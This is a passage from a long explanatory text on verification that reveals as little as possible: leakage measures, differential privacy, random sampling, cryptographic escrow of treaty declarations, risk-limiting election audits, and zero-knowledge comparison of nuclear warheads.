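Part of this result follows from the definitions, since a measure calculated from the true value should track errors about that value better than one that ignores it. The simulation also used only one property and simple statistics, and Macdonald and Kemp say more work is needed to understand how the measures behave for other distributions. Still, the simulation shows that the difference is large enough to matter to an owner who wants to know about one particular warhead. For a general comparison of two checks over many warheads, entropy might have served nearly as well.

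### Repeated checks, and the missing upper limit

When the inspector measures the same object again, the amounts learned from each measurement add up. The belief after the first reading becomes the prior for the next, so the total is the fall in D from start to finish. In the password example, an attacker who tries B next and fails knows that the answer is C, which adds 1 bit for a total of 6.64 bits.

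Each repetition of a measurement usually reveals less than the one before. Suppose there are two equally likely designs and a test that identifies the right one 80% of the time. The first reading reveals 0.28 bits on average, the second adds 0.18 and the third adds 0.13. The total stays below 1 bit however many readings the inspector takes, because 1 bit is enough to distinguish two equally likely designs. An owner who has accepted ten readings therefore risks little more by accepting an eleventh of the same kind.

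Macdonald and Kemp note an exception for results that are independent of each other. Four halving tests on the 16 designs are independent, so each reveals a full bit and together they identify the design. Smith makes the same comparison with passwords. Four guesses at a secret with 16 possible values can test at most four of them, whereas four questions of the form "is it larger than this?" will always find it. He rates a single guess and a single halving question equally, at 1 bit each, and concedes that this raises concerns about how his measure adds up over a series of questions. An owner who limits the number of questions but not their content therefore protects little. It is safer to work out what the whole permitted series would reveal before agreeing to any of it.

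In the example with the 80% test, the inspector's prior was correct. If the prior is wrong, there is no limit to how much the inspector can learn. The attacker in the password example gained 5.64 bits about a secret that takes only 1.6 bits to store, because the attacker also had to unlearn a false belief. An inspector who sees a result they had given one chance in a million gains about 20 bits, and if they had thought it impossible, the gain is infinite. Clarkson and colleagues avoid infinite gains by assuming that the attacker gives every possibility at least some minimum probability.

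Macdonald and Kemp show that assuming the prior that makes the learning largest is not a cautious choice for the owner. An inspector who starts out very wrong can learn a great deal and still finish with a poor idea of the truth. Raising the probability the inspector gives the true design from one in a million to one in a thousand is a gain of 10 bits but leaves the inspector thinking that design very unlikely, while going from one half to certainty is a gain of only 1 bit. So the owner should also calculate what the inspector would believe after the check. When it compares two checks, it should use the same assumptions about the inspector for both. Wagner and Eckhoff (2015) give the same advice in *Technical Privacy Metrics*, a survey of more than eighty privacy measures, and warn that assuming a weak adversary makes a system look more private than it is.

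### What differential privacy measures instead

Differential privacy is probably the best-known mathematical definition of privacy, but it was designed for a different problem, limiting how much one person's record can affect the published result of a calculation. It applies to a procedure that calculates something from a database and adds random noise to the result. The procedure is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases that differ in one person's record and any set of possible results, the probability of getting a result in that set from one database is at most e^ε times the probability from the other. With ε at 0.1, the two probabilities differ by at most about 11%, so an observer can hardly tell whether a particular person's record was there. With ε at 1, they may differ by a factor of up to about 2.7.

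An exact count fails this test for every ε. Changing one vote can turn a tally of four into a tally of three, and an observer who knew all the other votes could work out the one that changed. The leak is less severe by Smith's measure, which describes the whole set of ballots on average, whereas ε describes the worst case for one voter. If six people vote for one of two candidates at random, publishing the count raises the chance of guessing all six ballots from 1 in 64 to 7 in 64.

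In the *local* version, each person adds the noise before sharing their data. An inspector might ask 1,000 workers whether their employer has told them to break a safety rule. Each worker privately uses a random device that tells them to give the true answer three times in four and the opposite one time in four. Any one "yes" is deniable, because a worker who received the instruction is only three times as likely to say "yes" as one who did not (an ε of 1.1). But if 350 workers answer "yes", the inspector can estimate that about 200 received the instruction.

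Differential privacy protects the workers here but not the employer, because it limits what a result reveals about any one record, and the secret of a company or a state is often a fact about all the records together. It also cannot hide the claim being checked. The earlier check, with a false-alarm rate of 3% and a detection probability of 90%, flags violators 30 times as often as parties who comply, which corresponds to an ε of 3.4. If the inspector required an ε of 0.1 for the fact of compliance and kept the same false-alarm rate, the check could catch only 3.3% of violators. Differential privacy is therefore useful for protecting the people whose records an inspection uses, but not for comparing ways to inspect a single object.

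Even where the term "differential privacy" applies, it is not very informative without the value of ε. Saeidian and colleagues cite an analysis of Apple's use of the local version, which found that ε was small for each item of data but could total as much as 16 a day. An ε of 16 allows the two probabilities to differ by a factor of almost nine million.

### Why bits are not harm

If somebody could have been born on any day in the past 80 years, their date of birth reveals about 15 bits. The result of an HIV test reveals at most 1 bit on average, yet most people would rather disclose their date of birth.

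Macdonald and Kemp let the owner calculate how much an inspector would learn about each secret, multiply each figure by a weight and add the results. Suppose a state gives weight 1 to facts about a warhead's size and weight 50 to facts about its composition. A check that reveals 2 bits about size and 0.1 bits about composition scores 7. A check that reveals 5 bits about size and nothing about composition scores 5, so the state should prefer it even though it reveals more than twice as many bits. Two measurements that are harmless separately might together reveal a weapon's explosive yield, so the owner needs to list yield as a separate secret with its own weight.

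The weights are political as well as technical judgements. Macdonald and Kemp expect the owner to keep them secret, because they would reveal which facts the owner most wants to hide. This makes it hard for an inspector to find the least harmful check without the owner's help. The inspector could instead list every check that gives enough assurance and let the owner choose.

A fixed weight still does not account for who receives the information. Wagner and Eckhoff summarise the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea of *contextual integrity*, which ties information to the setting it came from, such as a hospital visit. Each setting has social norms for using and sharing information, and breaking those norms violates privacy. A patient expects a doctor to send a diagnosis to a specialist, but sending it to the patient's employer may cause severe harm, even though the number of bits is the same.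 Wagner and Eckhoff remark that the idea clearly defines a violation but offers no protection beyond policy and regulation. For an inspector, the idea means that disclosure depends on both what the check reveals and where the records may go afterwards.

Checks can reveal more when their results are combined. *Data Minimisation in Communication Protocols* (Veeningen, de Weger and Zannone, 2018) lists the facts in a system instead of counting bits, then works out which party learns each fact, which parties could pool what they know, and whether they could tell that two facts concern the same person. For example, two bars that each record only "over eighteen" next to a licence number can compare records and see that the same customer visited both. The method treats each fact as either known or unknown to a party, so it would miss the partial knowledge gained from a check that narrows 16 designs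 to two. But it can identify links between records that would be missed by counting the bits each check reveals.

### The dog-sniff cases

American law on drug dogs considers what kind of information a sniff reveals, but not how much. In both *Place* and *Caballes*, the U.S. Supreme Court relied on the fact that a sniff reveals only contraband. The driver in *Caballes* had been stopped for speeding and had marijuana in his trunk.

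In the terms used above, the Court gave zero weight to the fact that somebody is carrying contraband. The number of bits the sniff reveals about contraband therefore does not matter, and a perfect dog reveals nothing else. But the weight comes from the law, which can change. If a state legalizes marijuana, a dog trained to find it will reveal lawful possession, although neither the dog nor the number of bits has changed.

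Justice Ginsburg's dissent concerned a harm unrelated to information. According to The Vindicator's *Police power broadened for traffic stops*, she called a drug dog an "intimidating animal" and argued that bringing one to a traffic stop made the encounter broader and more adversarial. Justice Souter challenged the assumption that the dog reveals only contraband. Besides the laboratory tests mentioned earlier, he cited court cases involving dogs with error rates of up to 38%, as Reason reported, and he thought dogs might also alert to things people may lawfully own. The majority answered that the record contained no evidence that such errors undermined the assumption.

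Souter's objection also shows a limit of the measures in this section. In the earlier example of 1,000 cars, 20 contain drugs, and the dog alerts to those 20 and to 25 others. The sniff reveals only about 0.1 bits on average. When the dog alerts to an innocent driver's car, the officer's belief that it contains drugs rises from 2% to 44%. This moves the belief away from the truth, so by Macdonald and Kemp's measure the officer has learned −0.8 bits, but the driver is worse off because the officer now suspects them of a crime. A measure of how much an inspector learns about the truth cannot capture the harm of a false suspicion, so the inspector has to count false alarms separately.

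The count should also include the searches that follow false alerts. The inspector can add what a search would reveal, multiplied by the chance that one follows. In the example, 25 of the 980 innocent drivers, or 2.6%, would have their belongings exposed. If the dog alerted to one innocent car in five, 196 drivers would be exposed, nearly eight times as many, even though the sniff itself would look just as discreet.

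## Checking a random sample instead of everything

One of the simplest ways to reveal less is to look at fewer things. An inspector who wants to know whether a store matches its inventory can open a random sample of containers and leave the rest shut. Because the choice is random, the inspector can calculate in advance the probability of detecting a violation without knowing where it might be.

### How many items to draw

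Suppose a store holds N items, D of which are in violation. The inspector draws n items at random and always recognises a violation on seeing one. If C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from N, then C(N − D, n) of those choices miss every violation. The chance of drawing at least one violation is therefore

p = 1 − C(N − D, n)/C(N, n).

With 1,000 items and a required p of 0.95 (an earlier section explains how to set this figure), the formula gives these sample sizes:

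| Items in violation | Items to open | Items left shut |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 950 | 50 |
| 2 | 777 | 223 |
| 5 | 450 | 550 |
| 10 | 258 | 742 |
| 50 | 57 | 943 |

Sampling works well for detecting widespread violations but poorly for finding a single grave one, such as a stolen bomb in one of a thousand containers, because the chance of finding it equals the share of containers opened. A low chance of detection may still deter a violator. If the penalty is five times the gain, the chance only has to reach one in six, so opening 167 of the thousand containers is enough even for a single violation. But an inspector who has to prevent the harm must open nearly every container or find a less revealing check to run on all of them.

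In a large store, the sample size depends mainly on the share of items in violation. If the share is 1%, the inspector needs to check 258 items out of 1,000 but only about 300 out of 100,000. Sampling therefore leaves a larger proportion of items unchecked in larger stores.

The inspector does not know D and has to plan for the smallest violation that matters. In nuclear inspections, a thief can take a lot from a few containers or a little from many. According to Baker, inspectors therefore make quick, rough measurements of many containers to catch large removals, and precise measurements of a smaller random sample to catch small ones. Suppose 1,000 cans hold 1 kg of plutonium each, and the inspector wants a 90% chance of detecting the loss of 8 kg. If the thief empties eight cans, the inspector has to check 250 cans, but a rough weighing is enough. If the thief takes 80 g from each of 100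 cans, a rough weighing would miss the loss, but the inspector has to measure only 22 cans precisely. The more revealing measurement is therefore needed on fewer cans.

Sampling does not reduce what the inspector learns from each item opened. Because a random sample is representative, it protects facts about particular items much better than facts about the whole stock, such as its average age. Repeated samples also reveal more items over time. For example, an inspector who draws a new random sample of 258 from the same 1,000 items every year will have seen about 78% of them after five years.

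### Fixing the declaration first

A sample tests a declaration, so the inspected party has to make the declaration before it knows which items the inspector will draw. Suppose ten of the 1,000 containers are empty. If the operator knows which 258 the inspector will open, it can refill any empty ones among them from containers that will stay shut, or correct the inventory for those 258 alone. The detection probability then drops from 95% to almost zero.

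The IAEA has a simple way to make operators report material before they know whether it will be checked. Baker describes "mailbox declarations", in which a plant's operator reports certain nuclear materials on receiving them and must hold them for a set time. Inspectors may arrive at random and at short notice to compare the material with the report.

Sampling this way requires giving the inspector the whole declaration, which a state may refuse to do if the list itself is secret. The state can instead give the inspector a commitment to the declaration. It runs the declaration through a *cryptographic hash function*, which turns a file of any length into a short string, and hands over only the string. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string, so the declaration stays hidden. Nobody knows how to construct two files with the same string either, so the state cannot later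 substitute a different declaration.

If a state hashed only a short statement such as "no site here", an inspector could guess the words, hash them and see that the strings matched. The state therefore adds a long random number to the statement before hashing it. To open the commitment, the state hands over the statement and the number, and the inspector hashes them together and compares the result with the original string.

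Georgia's election officials used a hash in this way in June 2026, according to The Citizen's *Raffensperger Announces Primary Runoff Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Accurate Vote Count* (2026). On the day they began hand-counting randomly selected batches of ballots, one of them posted the hash of the file of machine tallies for every batch. They later published the file, so anyone could check that nobody had altered the tallies since.

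A commitment fixes a false declaration as firmly as a true one. The inspector still has to compare what it contains with the world.

### Sealing a map of weapon sites

*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) proposes an escrow, built from a set of commitments, for talks between the United States and North Korea. The United States wanted a complete declaration of nuclear sites at the start. North Korea had reason to fear that this would give the Americans a list of targets, which they would keep if the talks collapsed. The escrow would work in five steps.

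1. North Korea lays a grid over its territory, with a point for every minute of latitude and longitude. This makes 151,200 points, roughly a mile apart.
2. It writes a statement for every point. Nearly all the statements record that nothing is there, since the expected number of sites is only 100 to 200. For a real site, the statement gives the type, coordinates and status, and includes a further commitment to the inventory, so that North Korea can reveal the location before the contents. It also includes a random number from the inspectors, which shows that the statement is not an old one.
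3. It hashes each statement, hashes the results in pairs, and continues pairing until one hash remains. This structure is a *Merkle tree*. North Korea hands over the final hash, which is short enough to write on a piece of paper.
4. To open one site, it reveals the statement and the neighbouring hash at each of the 18 levels up to the top. The inspectors recompute the path and check that it ends in the hash they already hold. They learn nothing about any other point.
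5. The inspectors visit the site, compare it with the statement and tag what they find. The next site is opened when the talks have advanced far enough.

North Korea would also agree not to move weapons between sites, and satellites could watch for movements. Otherwise it could truck the same missiles from one inspection to the next.

The assurance depends heavily on who chooses the order of visits. Suppose there are 150 sites and the statements for ten are false. If the inspectors visit 50 sites at random, they have a 98.5% chance of reaching at least one of the ten. If North Korea chooses, it can leave those ten until last, and the first 140 visits will find nothing wrong. Philippe and colleagues recognise that random selection would give the United States more confidence, but expect that North Korea may prefer to begin with sites already known or less sensitive. They do not explain how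 to make a random selection. Drawing grid points at random would work poorly because fewer than one in 750 would contain a site, so the inspectors would probably need a separate, numbered list of sealed sites.

Hash functions and Merkle trees are established tools, but the escrow is only a design, and Philippe and colleagues report no trial of it.

### Sealed histories for individual warheads

A map of sites goes out of date as weapons move. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) proposes giving each American and Russian warhead a sealed "passport". Whenever a warhead is moved, repaired or dismantled, its owner adds an entry with the time, place, operation, components and people responsible, and sends the other country a commitment to it. Each entry also contains the hash of the previous one, so changing an old entry would break the chain.

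The owner attaches a zero-knowledge proof (explained in a later section) that the new entry follows the treaty's rules, for example that a journey took a permitted length of time. If a blizzard delays a train beyond the limit, the owner cannot produce the usual proof and has to flag an exception and explain it.

The other country cannot tell which commitments concern the same warhead, or even how many warheads there are. At agreed intervals, it may pick some commitments and ask to see particular fields. The owner reveals those fields, with enough hashes to show that they match the commitments, and keeps the rest sealed.

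The fields can still let an inspector infer information they don't contain. In one of the paper's examples, Russia asks about an entry and learns that it records maintenance at the Pantex plant in Texas. Maintenance does not move a warhead, so once Russia sees the link to the previous entry, it knows the warhead was at Pantex then too.

This proposal has had more testing than the escrow. The team wrote a working prototype and ran 92 test cases for the Russian side and 59 for the American side. Preparing each proof took an average of about 37 minutes, and checking it took less than 25 milliseconds. At 10,000 updates a day, the volume Perry uses to estimate storage, preparing the proofs would require about 260 machines like the one used in the tests, running continuously, which a nuclear power could easily afford. The team also showed a proof of concept to the U.S. State Department in 2023.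 But the passports and treaty rules in the tests were realistic inventions, so the tests show that the software works without showing that two militaries could run it.

The passports use an American and a Russian hash function side by side, because neither country trusts the other's. A cheat would have to defeat both functions to replace an entry, but anyone who could reverse either one would learn the contents. Each country would therefore have to trust both functions to keep its secrets, probably for decades, because the other side keeps the commitments.

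### Election audits

Election officials already use this sequence of declaration, random draw and comparison in *risk-limiting audits*, which check a reported result against randomly selected paper ballots. *Risk-Limiting Tallies* (2019) defines the *risk limit* as the largest chance that the audit will fail to correct a wrong outcome. With a limit of 5%, the detection probability is at least 95% if the reported winner actually lost. If the sample leaves too much doubt, officials draw more ballots and, if necessary, count them all.

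The samples can be small because an error that changes the winner of a large election has to affect many ballots. In November 2026, Texas began auditing a Senate race with a margin of nearly 1.2 million votes in about 10 million ballots, according to Houston Public Media's *Texas Secretary of State launches first-of-its-kind audit of U.S. Senate election* (2026). Each vote switched from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two, so the machines would have had to misread at least 6% of ballots to name the wrong winner. By the sampling formula, 49 random ballots would then include at least one misread ballot with 95% probability. A real audit needs more ballots, partly because it has to allow for harmless errors.

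How many more depends on the method:

| Method | What the auditors do | If the margin halves |
|---|---|---|
| Ballot comparison | Compare single ballots with the machine's record of each | About twice as many ballots |
| Batch comparison | Count whole batches and compare the totals with the machine's | About twice as many batches |
| Ballot polling | See whether the drawn ballots favour the reported winner | About four times as many ballots |

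According to *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (Fuller, Harrison and Russell, 2026), auditing a Connecticut election with a 1% margin and a 5% risk limit requires checking about 1,200 ballots by ballot comparison, but over 500,000 by batch comparison. Some places still use batches because their voting machines drop ballots into a bin in random order. This prevents anyone from matching a ballot to a voter, but it also makes it laborious to find the ballot that belongs to a given record. Fuller and colleagues propose drawing a paper ballot first and then looking up its record by a number printed on it. They also test for duplicate numbers, because if several ballots share a number, a cheat can invent records that match no ballot, and auditors who start from the ballots will never check those records.

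*Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) reported only four known risk-limiting audits. Sixteen states now use them, according to Radcliffe's *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep* (2026). Colorado has held one for every statewide election since 2017. Officials there roll 20 ten-sided dice in public, and software uses the resulting number to pick the ballots. In the July 2026 audit, Boulder County compared 289 of about 100,000 ballots with their records and found no discrepancies, according to its *Official Results for 2026 Statewide Primary Election Posted following successful Risk-Limiting Audit* (2026).

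The Colorado Department of State's *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2025 Coordinated Election* (2025) reports that the audits have never found a discrepancy caused by a voting system malfunction. This is encouraging about the machines, but it also means that confidence in the audits' ability to catch a wrong outcome comes from the mathematics rather than past successes.

Publishing ballot records can help someone buy or coerce votes, even though ballots carry no names. The buyer or coercer can tell a voter to mark the minor contests in an unusual pattern, then look for that pattern in the records. *MERGE* (2024) describes a scheme called VAULT that counters this by hiding each ballot's record unless the audit selects it.

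Georgia also ran a complete check of its November 2026 election, using images of all 4.2 million ballots. It found 204 discrepancies, none of which would have changed an outcome, according to CBS News' *Secretary of State finds few discrepancies in Georgia midterm election ballot audit* (2026). A random sample of 1,200 ballots would have had about a 6% chance of including any of them. Missing such discrepancies does not matter in a statewide race with a comfortable margin, but it could matter in a village election decided by one vote.

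### Items that nobody declared

A random sample can include only items on the list from which the inspector draws it. If a state declares 1,000 warheads and hides 50 more in a tunnel, an inspector could examine all 1,000 and find nothing wrong. The inspector needs separate evidence that the list is complete. (Undeclared computing, which a later section covers, presents the same problem.)

In an election audit, the list is the *ballot manifest*, which gives the number of ballots in each batch. Fuller and colleagues warn that errors in it about as large as the margin can invalidate the risk limit. Officials usually guard against this by counting the ballots in every batch by hand, which can take far longer than the audit. Fuller and colleagues suggest weighing the batches instead, which gives rough counts that do not depend on the voting machines. Officials would then test the machines' counts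 against these estimates and against exact counts of a random sample of batches. In their model, this makes a ballot-comparison audit in California about 438 times faster at a 3% margin. Officials can also compare the ballots with the voter rolls. Boulder County checks that it has not counted more votes than ballots cast, or accepted more ballots than there are eligible voters.

Nuclear inspectors have no list like the voter rolls to help them check for undeclared facilities. After Iraq came close to building a bomb using secret facilities, the IAEA negotiated agreements called Additional Protocols, which over half of the states without nuclear weapons have adopted. These allow inspectors to visit almost any location and swab surfaces for traces of nuclear material, but someone has to suspect the location first. Baker finds that the IAEA depends mainly on tips from national intelligence agencies,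 which use satellites, spies and trade records, and that its process for finding secret facilities is less thorough than its checks on declared ones. In states without an Additional Protocol, the IAEA does not certify that there are no secret facilities.

Requiring a detailed declaration helps even if the state lies, because it gives outsiders more statements to test. Syria told the IAEA that it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield hospital radiation rooms, but the shipping documents listed the purpose as acid filtration. The IAEA cited this inconsistency in a report in which it concluded that Syria had very likely tried to build a secret reactor.

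The North Korean escrow would make such contradictions easier to prove, because it includes a statement for every empty point. If a satellite saw suspicious activity, the United States could name the coordinates and North Korea would have to show whether it had declared a site there. If it had, the inspectors would wait to visit the site in its turn. If it had not, they would make a special inspection. Philippe and colleagues argue that this risk of exposure would encourage North Korea to declare everything at the outset, though that applies only to sites that outsiders have some chance of noticing. Challenges would also need a limit, because each one reveals whether a declared site is there, and with enough of them the United States could reconstruct the map.

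Warhead passports are more vulnerable to omissions. Because the commitments hide the number of warheads, they don't reveal whether a warhead was never given a passport. Perry argues that both countries have strong reasons to keep their internal inventories accurate, because losing track of a warhead would be dangerous and foreign intelligence might expose false records. This makes it likely that each country knows where its warheads are, but not that it enters all of them in the shared system. Perry presents the passports as a way to avoid intrusive physical inspections, but concedes that any treaty limiting warheads would also need on-site inspections and technical monitoring.

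## Measuring an object without showing the measurement: nuclear warheads

A sealed declaration can commit a state to what it has said about its warheads, but it cannot show that the object in a container is a warhead. Somebody has to measure the object to establish that, and a good measurement of a nuclear warhead would reveal its design.

Earlier treaties avoided the problem by counting missiles and bombers. Perry explains that New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, attributed a number of warheads to each delivery system and did not monitor the warheads themselves. Yan and Glaser (2015) expect in *Nuclear Warhead Verification* that future treaties may limit the total number of warheads, so inspectors would have to examine them one by one. Macdonald and Kemp warn that without such checks, a state could dismantle fake warheads in front of the inspectors and keep the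 real ones in a secret reserve. They add that fear of leaks has kept anyone from using warhead authentication in practice for more than fifty years.

The fear that measuring a warhead would reveal its design is reasonable. Each radioactive isotope emits gamma rays at its own set of energies, so a detailed spectrum shows what an object is made of. A radiograph taken with neutrons, which pass through heavy metals better than X-rays do, shows the shape and arrangement of the parts.

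### Attributes and templates

The *attribute method* tests whether the object has a few properties that both sides agree a warhead should have, such as containing more than a stated mass of plutonium. The *template method* tests whether the object has the same radiation signature as a reference warhead.

From 1996 to 2002 Russia, the United States and the IAEA worked on an attribute system under the Trilateral Initiative. According to Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, the system confirmed only that plutonium was present, that its mass was at least a set minimum, and that its isotopic mix was within limits. Governments have preferred such systems mainly because they need no secret object for comparison. But once the parties have set the thresholds, the host (the state that owns the warheads) knows exactly which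 frauds will pass. If the minimum were 2 kg and a warhead held 4 kg, the host could present a 2 kg lump of plutonium and keep the rest.

Measuring mass is also hard when the inspector may not know the object's shape, because dense metal absorbs much of its own radiation and a thick lump can look like a smaller one. *Measurement Techniques for Warhead Authentication with Attributes* (Göttsche and Kirchner, 2014) surveys the available gamma and neutron measurements and assesses how well each one characterises an item whose configuration the inspector does not fully know.

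With a template, there is no need to interpret the signature. The best-known example is the Trusted Radiation Identification System, built by Sandia National Laboratories, a U.S. weapons laboratory. It reduces an object's gamma spectrum to 16 numbers and compares them with those of a reference object. Glaser, Barak and colleagues (2020), in *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, report that the Pantex plant has used an earlier version since 1994 to confirm the identity of plutonium *pits*, the cores of warheads, inside their containers. This is good evidence that a template can recognise a pit from very little data. But at Pantex the United States was checking its own property, and did not have to convince a rival that the machine could be trusted.

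| | Attribute method | Template method |
|---|---|---|
| What a pass proves | The object meets the agreed thresholds | The object closely matches the reference |
| What a pass reveals about the design | That the agreed properties hold | Nothing, if the reference's design stays secret |
| What it assumes | The thresholds distinguish warheads from other objects | The reference is a real warhead |
| Easiest fraud | An object that barely meets the thresholds | A false reference |

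Matching a warhead to a template proves more than checking a set of attributes, and reveals less about the design. Glaser and colleagues think deep cuts in nuclear arsenals would require templates, because they can distinguish one type of warhead from another and show that nobody has removed any of the material. With either method, though, the raw measurement reveals far more than the result, and a person or machine has to derive the result from it.

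### Information barriers and the double trust problem

The usual solution is an *information barrier*, a sealed instrument that takes the whole measurement and displays only the result. Inside it, a detector registers the radiation, a processor compares the reading with a threshold or a template in its memory, and a green or red light shows the result. A shielded case blocks radio signals and other stray emissions that could reveal the reading, and the memory should go blank if someone opens the case or cuts the power. Every measurement should also take the same amount of time, to prevent the timing leak mentioned earlier.

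Both the host and the inspector have to trust this box. Assuring the host that it does not store or transmit the secret is called *certification*. Assuring the inspector that the green light means a real match is called *authentication*. The inspector needs this assurance because a host could, for instance, hide a switch that turns the light green whatever is in the container.

Each side wants to be the last to examine the measuring device. The inspector cannot take it home after it has measured a warhead, because it might still hold secret data. The host will probably have had custody of the device before the inspection and could have altered it then. Every extra component gives the host another place to hide a switch and the inspector another place to hide a transmitter.

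With joint design, both sides know what the instrument should contain, but not whether a particular copy follows the drawings. They can check this by choosing copies at random. Suppose they build ten identical instruments. The inspector picks one at random for the inspection and takes the other nine away to dismantle before any has been near a warhead. If the host has rigged one instrument, it escapes detection only if the inspector picks that one for the inspection, a one-in-ten chance. If the host has rigged two or more, the inspector will certainly take at least one of them home. The host can likewise take a few apart to look for transmitters. The instrument that measures the warhead never leaves the host's site.

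This assumes that a laboratory can find the alteration by taking an instrument apart, which is difficult with modern chips. Random choice also does not protect against a flaw that both sides missed in the common design or that a supplier built into every copy.

Britain and Norway tried out joint design in a programme that began in 2007. Norway has no nuclear weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty prohibits Britain from helping it to acquire them, so the two had to develop an information barrier without sharing any weapon secrets. In a 2009 exercise in Norway, Norwegians played the nuclear-armed host and British officials played inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons. A radioactive cobalt source stood in for the weapon's plutonium. The exercise showed that a country with nuclear weapons and one without could agree on an instrument and on procedures for using it. It could not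 show whether the instrument would recognise a warhead or resist a determined cheat, because the exercise used no warhead and both governments wanted it to succeed.

### A measurement that never records the secret

An information barrier has to guard secret data because it collects them. Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed to avoid collecting them at all, using the idea of a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. (The next section explains the mathematical kind.)

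An example with marbles illustrates the idea. The owner of two bags wants to prove that both hold the same number of marbles without revealing the number. The owner privately prepares ten pairs of buckets, putting the same large random number of marbles in both buckets of each pair. The inspector counts nine of the pairs and finds that the buckets in each pair match. The owner then empties one bag into each bucket of the tenth pair, and the inspector counts the totals. If they are equal, the bags almost certainly matched, but the inspector cannot tell how many marbles were in the buckets at the start.

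Their first version for warheads relied on a hypothetical detector that would start from a random count. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, published in *Nature* in 2014, instead uses *bubble detectors*, tubes of clear gel filled with tiny droplets of liquid. A fast neutron that hits a droplet can make it boil into a visible bubble, which stays in the gel. The detectors contain no electronics that either side could tamper with. Bubbles accumulate over successive exposures, so the host can put a secret number of them in a detector before the inspection begins.

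The inspection would go as follows, with one reference warhead and one warhead to be tested:

1. The inspectors pick the reference at random from weapons on active missiles or bombers. Both objects go into closed containers, and both sides watch over them from then on.
2. The parties agree on a number, N_max, the count that a detector would reach if nothing stood between it and the neutron source.
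3. The inspectors announce the angles from which they want to test the objects.
4. The host, working alone, preloads two identical-looking sets of detectors. At each position the preload is N_max minus the count that a genuine warhead would add. Together the preloads make a photographic negative of the warhead's radiograph, so they are as secret as the design, and the host covers the detectors to hide them.
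5. The inspectors decide at random which set to use with which object.
6. Neutrons pass through each object onto its detectors. Both sides measure the total dose.
7. The parties uncover the detectors and count the bubbles. If the objects match, every detector shows N_max, apart from random scatter.

Suppose N_max is 1,000 and a genuine warhead lets 400 counts through at one position. The host preloads 600 counts there, for a total of 1,000. Behind a thinner part of the warhead, where 700 counts get through, the host preloads 300, and the total is again 1,000. The inspectors see 1,000 at every position, a number they knew in advance.

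Random scatter in the counts could also reveal what the totals conceal. These counts follow a *Poisson distribution*, whose variance equals its average, so a count averaging 1,000 typically varies by about √1,000, or 32. If the host could preload exactly 600 bubbles every time, only the 400 from the measurement would vary, by about 20. An inspector who saw enough results could infer the 400 from that variation. The host therefore creates the preload with neutrons too, so that it also varies randomly and the total has exactly the same scatter as a single count averaging 1,000.

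### Why the inspector chooses the pairing

Without step 5, the host could present a fake along with preloads made for it. If the fake lets 500 counts through, a preload of 500 produces the expected total of 1,000. With step 5, the host has to prepare both sets of preloads before learning which object each will go with, so the set made for the fake could end up with the genuine reference and produce the wrong total.

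| Pairing | Reference lets 400 through | Fake lets 500 through |
|---|---|---|
| Each object gets the set made for it | 600 + 400 = 1,000 | 500 + 500 = 1,000 |
| The inspectors swap the sets | 500 + 400 = 900 | 600 + 500 = 1,100 |

If the sets are swapped, the totals at this one position differ from 1,000 by about three times the usual scatter, and a real test would use many positions. If the host makes both sets for the genuine warhead, the fake gives 1,100 whichever set it gets. The host's best option is therefore to prepare one set for each object and hope they are paired as planned, which happens half the time. The inspectors can repeat the test with new preloads. Glaser and Goldston (2015) put the confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five, in slides for a talk with the same title as the *Nature* article.

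Testing more objects together makes cheating harder. With n objects including the reference, let β be the chance that the measurement fails to notice a mismatch. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, show that a cheating host escapes with a probability of at most

1/n + β(1 − 1/n).

The first term is the chance that the pairing suits the host, and the second is the chance that it does not but the measurement fails to detect the mismatch. With ten objects and a β of 0.1, the total is 0.19, so the detection probability is at least 0.81. Under the deterrence condition given earlier, that is enough to deter cheating if the penalty is at least about a quarter of what the host would gain. A host who replaces all nine warheads with identical fakes runs no more risk than one who replaces a single warhead,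 because in both cases only one preloaded set differs from the rest. A second independent round would cut the chance of escaping detection to under 4%.

### Simulations and experiments

Before building anything, the designers simulated the measurement on the British Test Object, a set of nested shells of tungsten, steel, graphite and other materials that laboratories use to calibrate imaging equipment. It contains no nuclear material. In the simulation reported in *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier* (2013), Glaser, Barak and Goldston replaced the tungsten with lead of the same dimensions. They set N_max at 1,000 and the false-alarm rate at 5%. With 60 to 65 detectors, their best statistical test missed the substitution less than 1% of the time. Some other standard tests needed up to 150 detectors to do as well.

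Exchanging all the tungsten is a crude fraud. The *Nature* article simulates a subtler one, removing 543 grams, or 7% of the tungsten, from one side of the outer ring. It also raises N_max to 5,000, which makes small differences easier to see because random scatter is about 3% of a count of 1,000 but only 1.4% of a count of 5,000. The article concludes that the method can distinguish well between objects while revealing nothing.

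These simulations used neutrons of 14 million electronvolts (MeV). Such neutrons penetrate heavy metal well, but they cause fission about as readily in uranium-238, which cannot sustain a bomb's chain reaction, as in uranium-235, which can. A fake with the right shape but the wrong isotopes might therefore be hard to spot. Glaser and Goldston propose a second measurement with neutrons of about 0.3 MeV, and have simulated it on a ball of plutonium, lowering the share of plutonium-239 from 93.7% to 81.2%.

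Philippe and colleagues carried out the first physical test, at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. In place of a warhead, they used a pattern of two-inch aluminium and steel cubes under an aluminium hood, with a row of seven bubble detectors behind it. They preloaded the detectors with the complement of the reference pattern, then exposed them to 14 MeV neutrons through either the same pattern or an altered one. Each exposure lasted about four minutes, and they summed ten exposures for each pattern, giving an N_max of 1,191.

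The test for a match squared each detector's deviation from N_max, divided it by the expected variance, and added the seven results. A matching object should score about 7.

| Object under the hood | Score | Chance that a matching object would score as high |
|---|---|---|
| Same pattern as the reference | 6.6 | 47% |
| Pattern reversed left to right | 453 | Less than 1 in 10¹⁶ |
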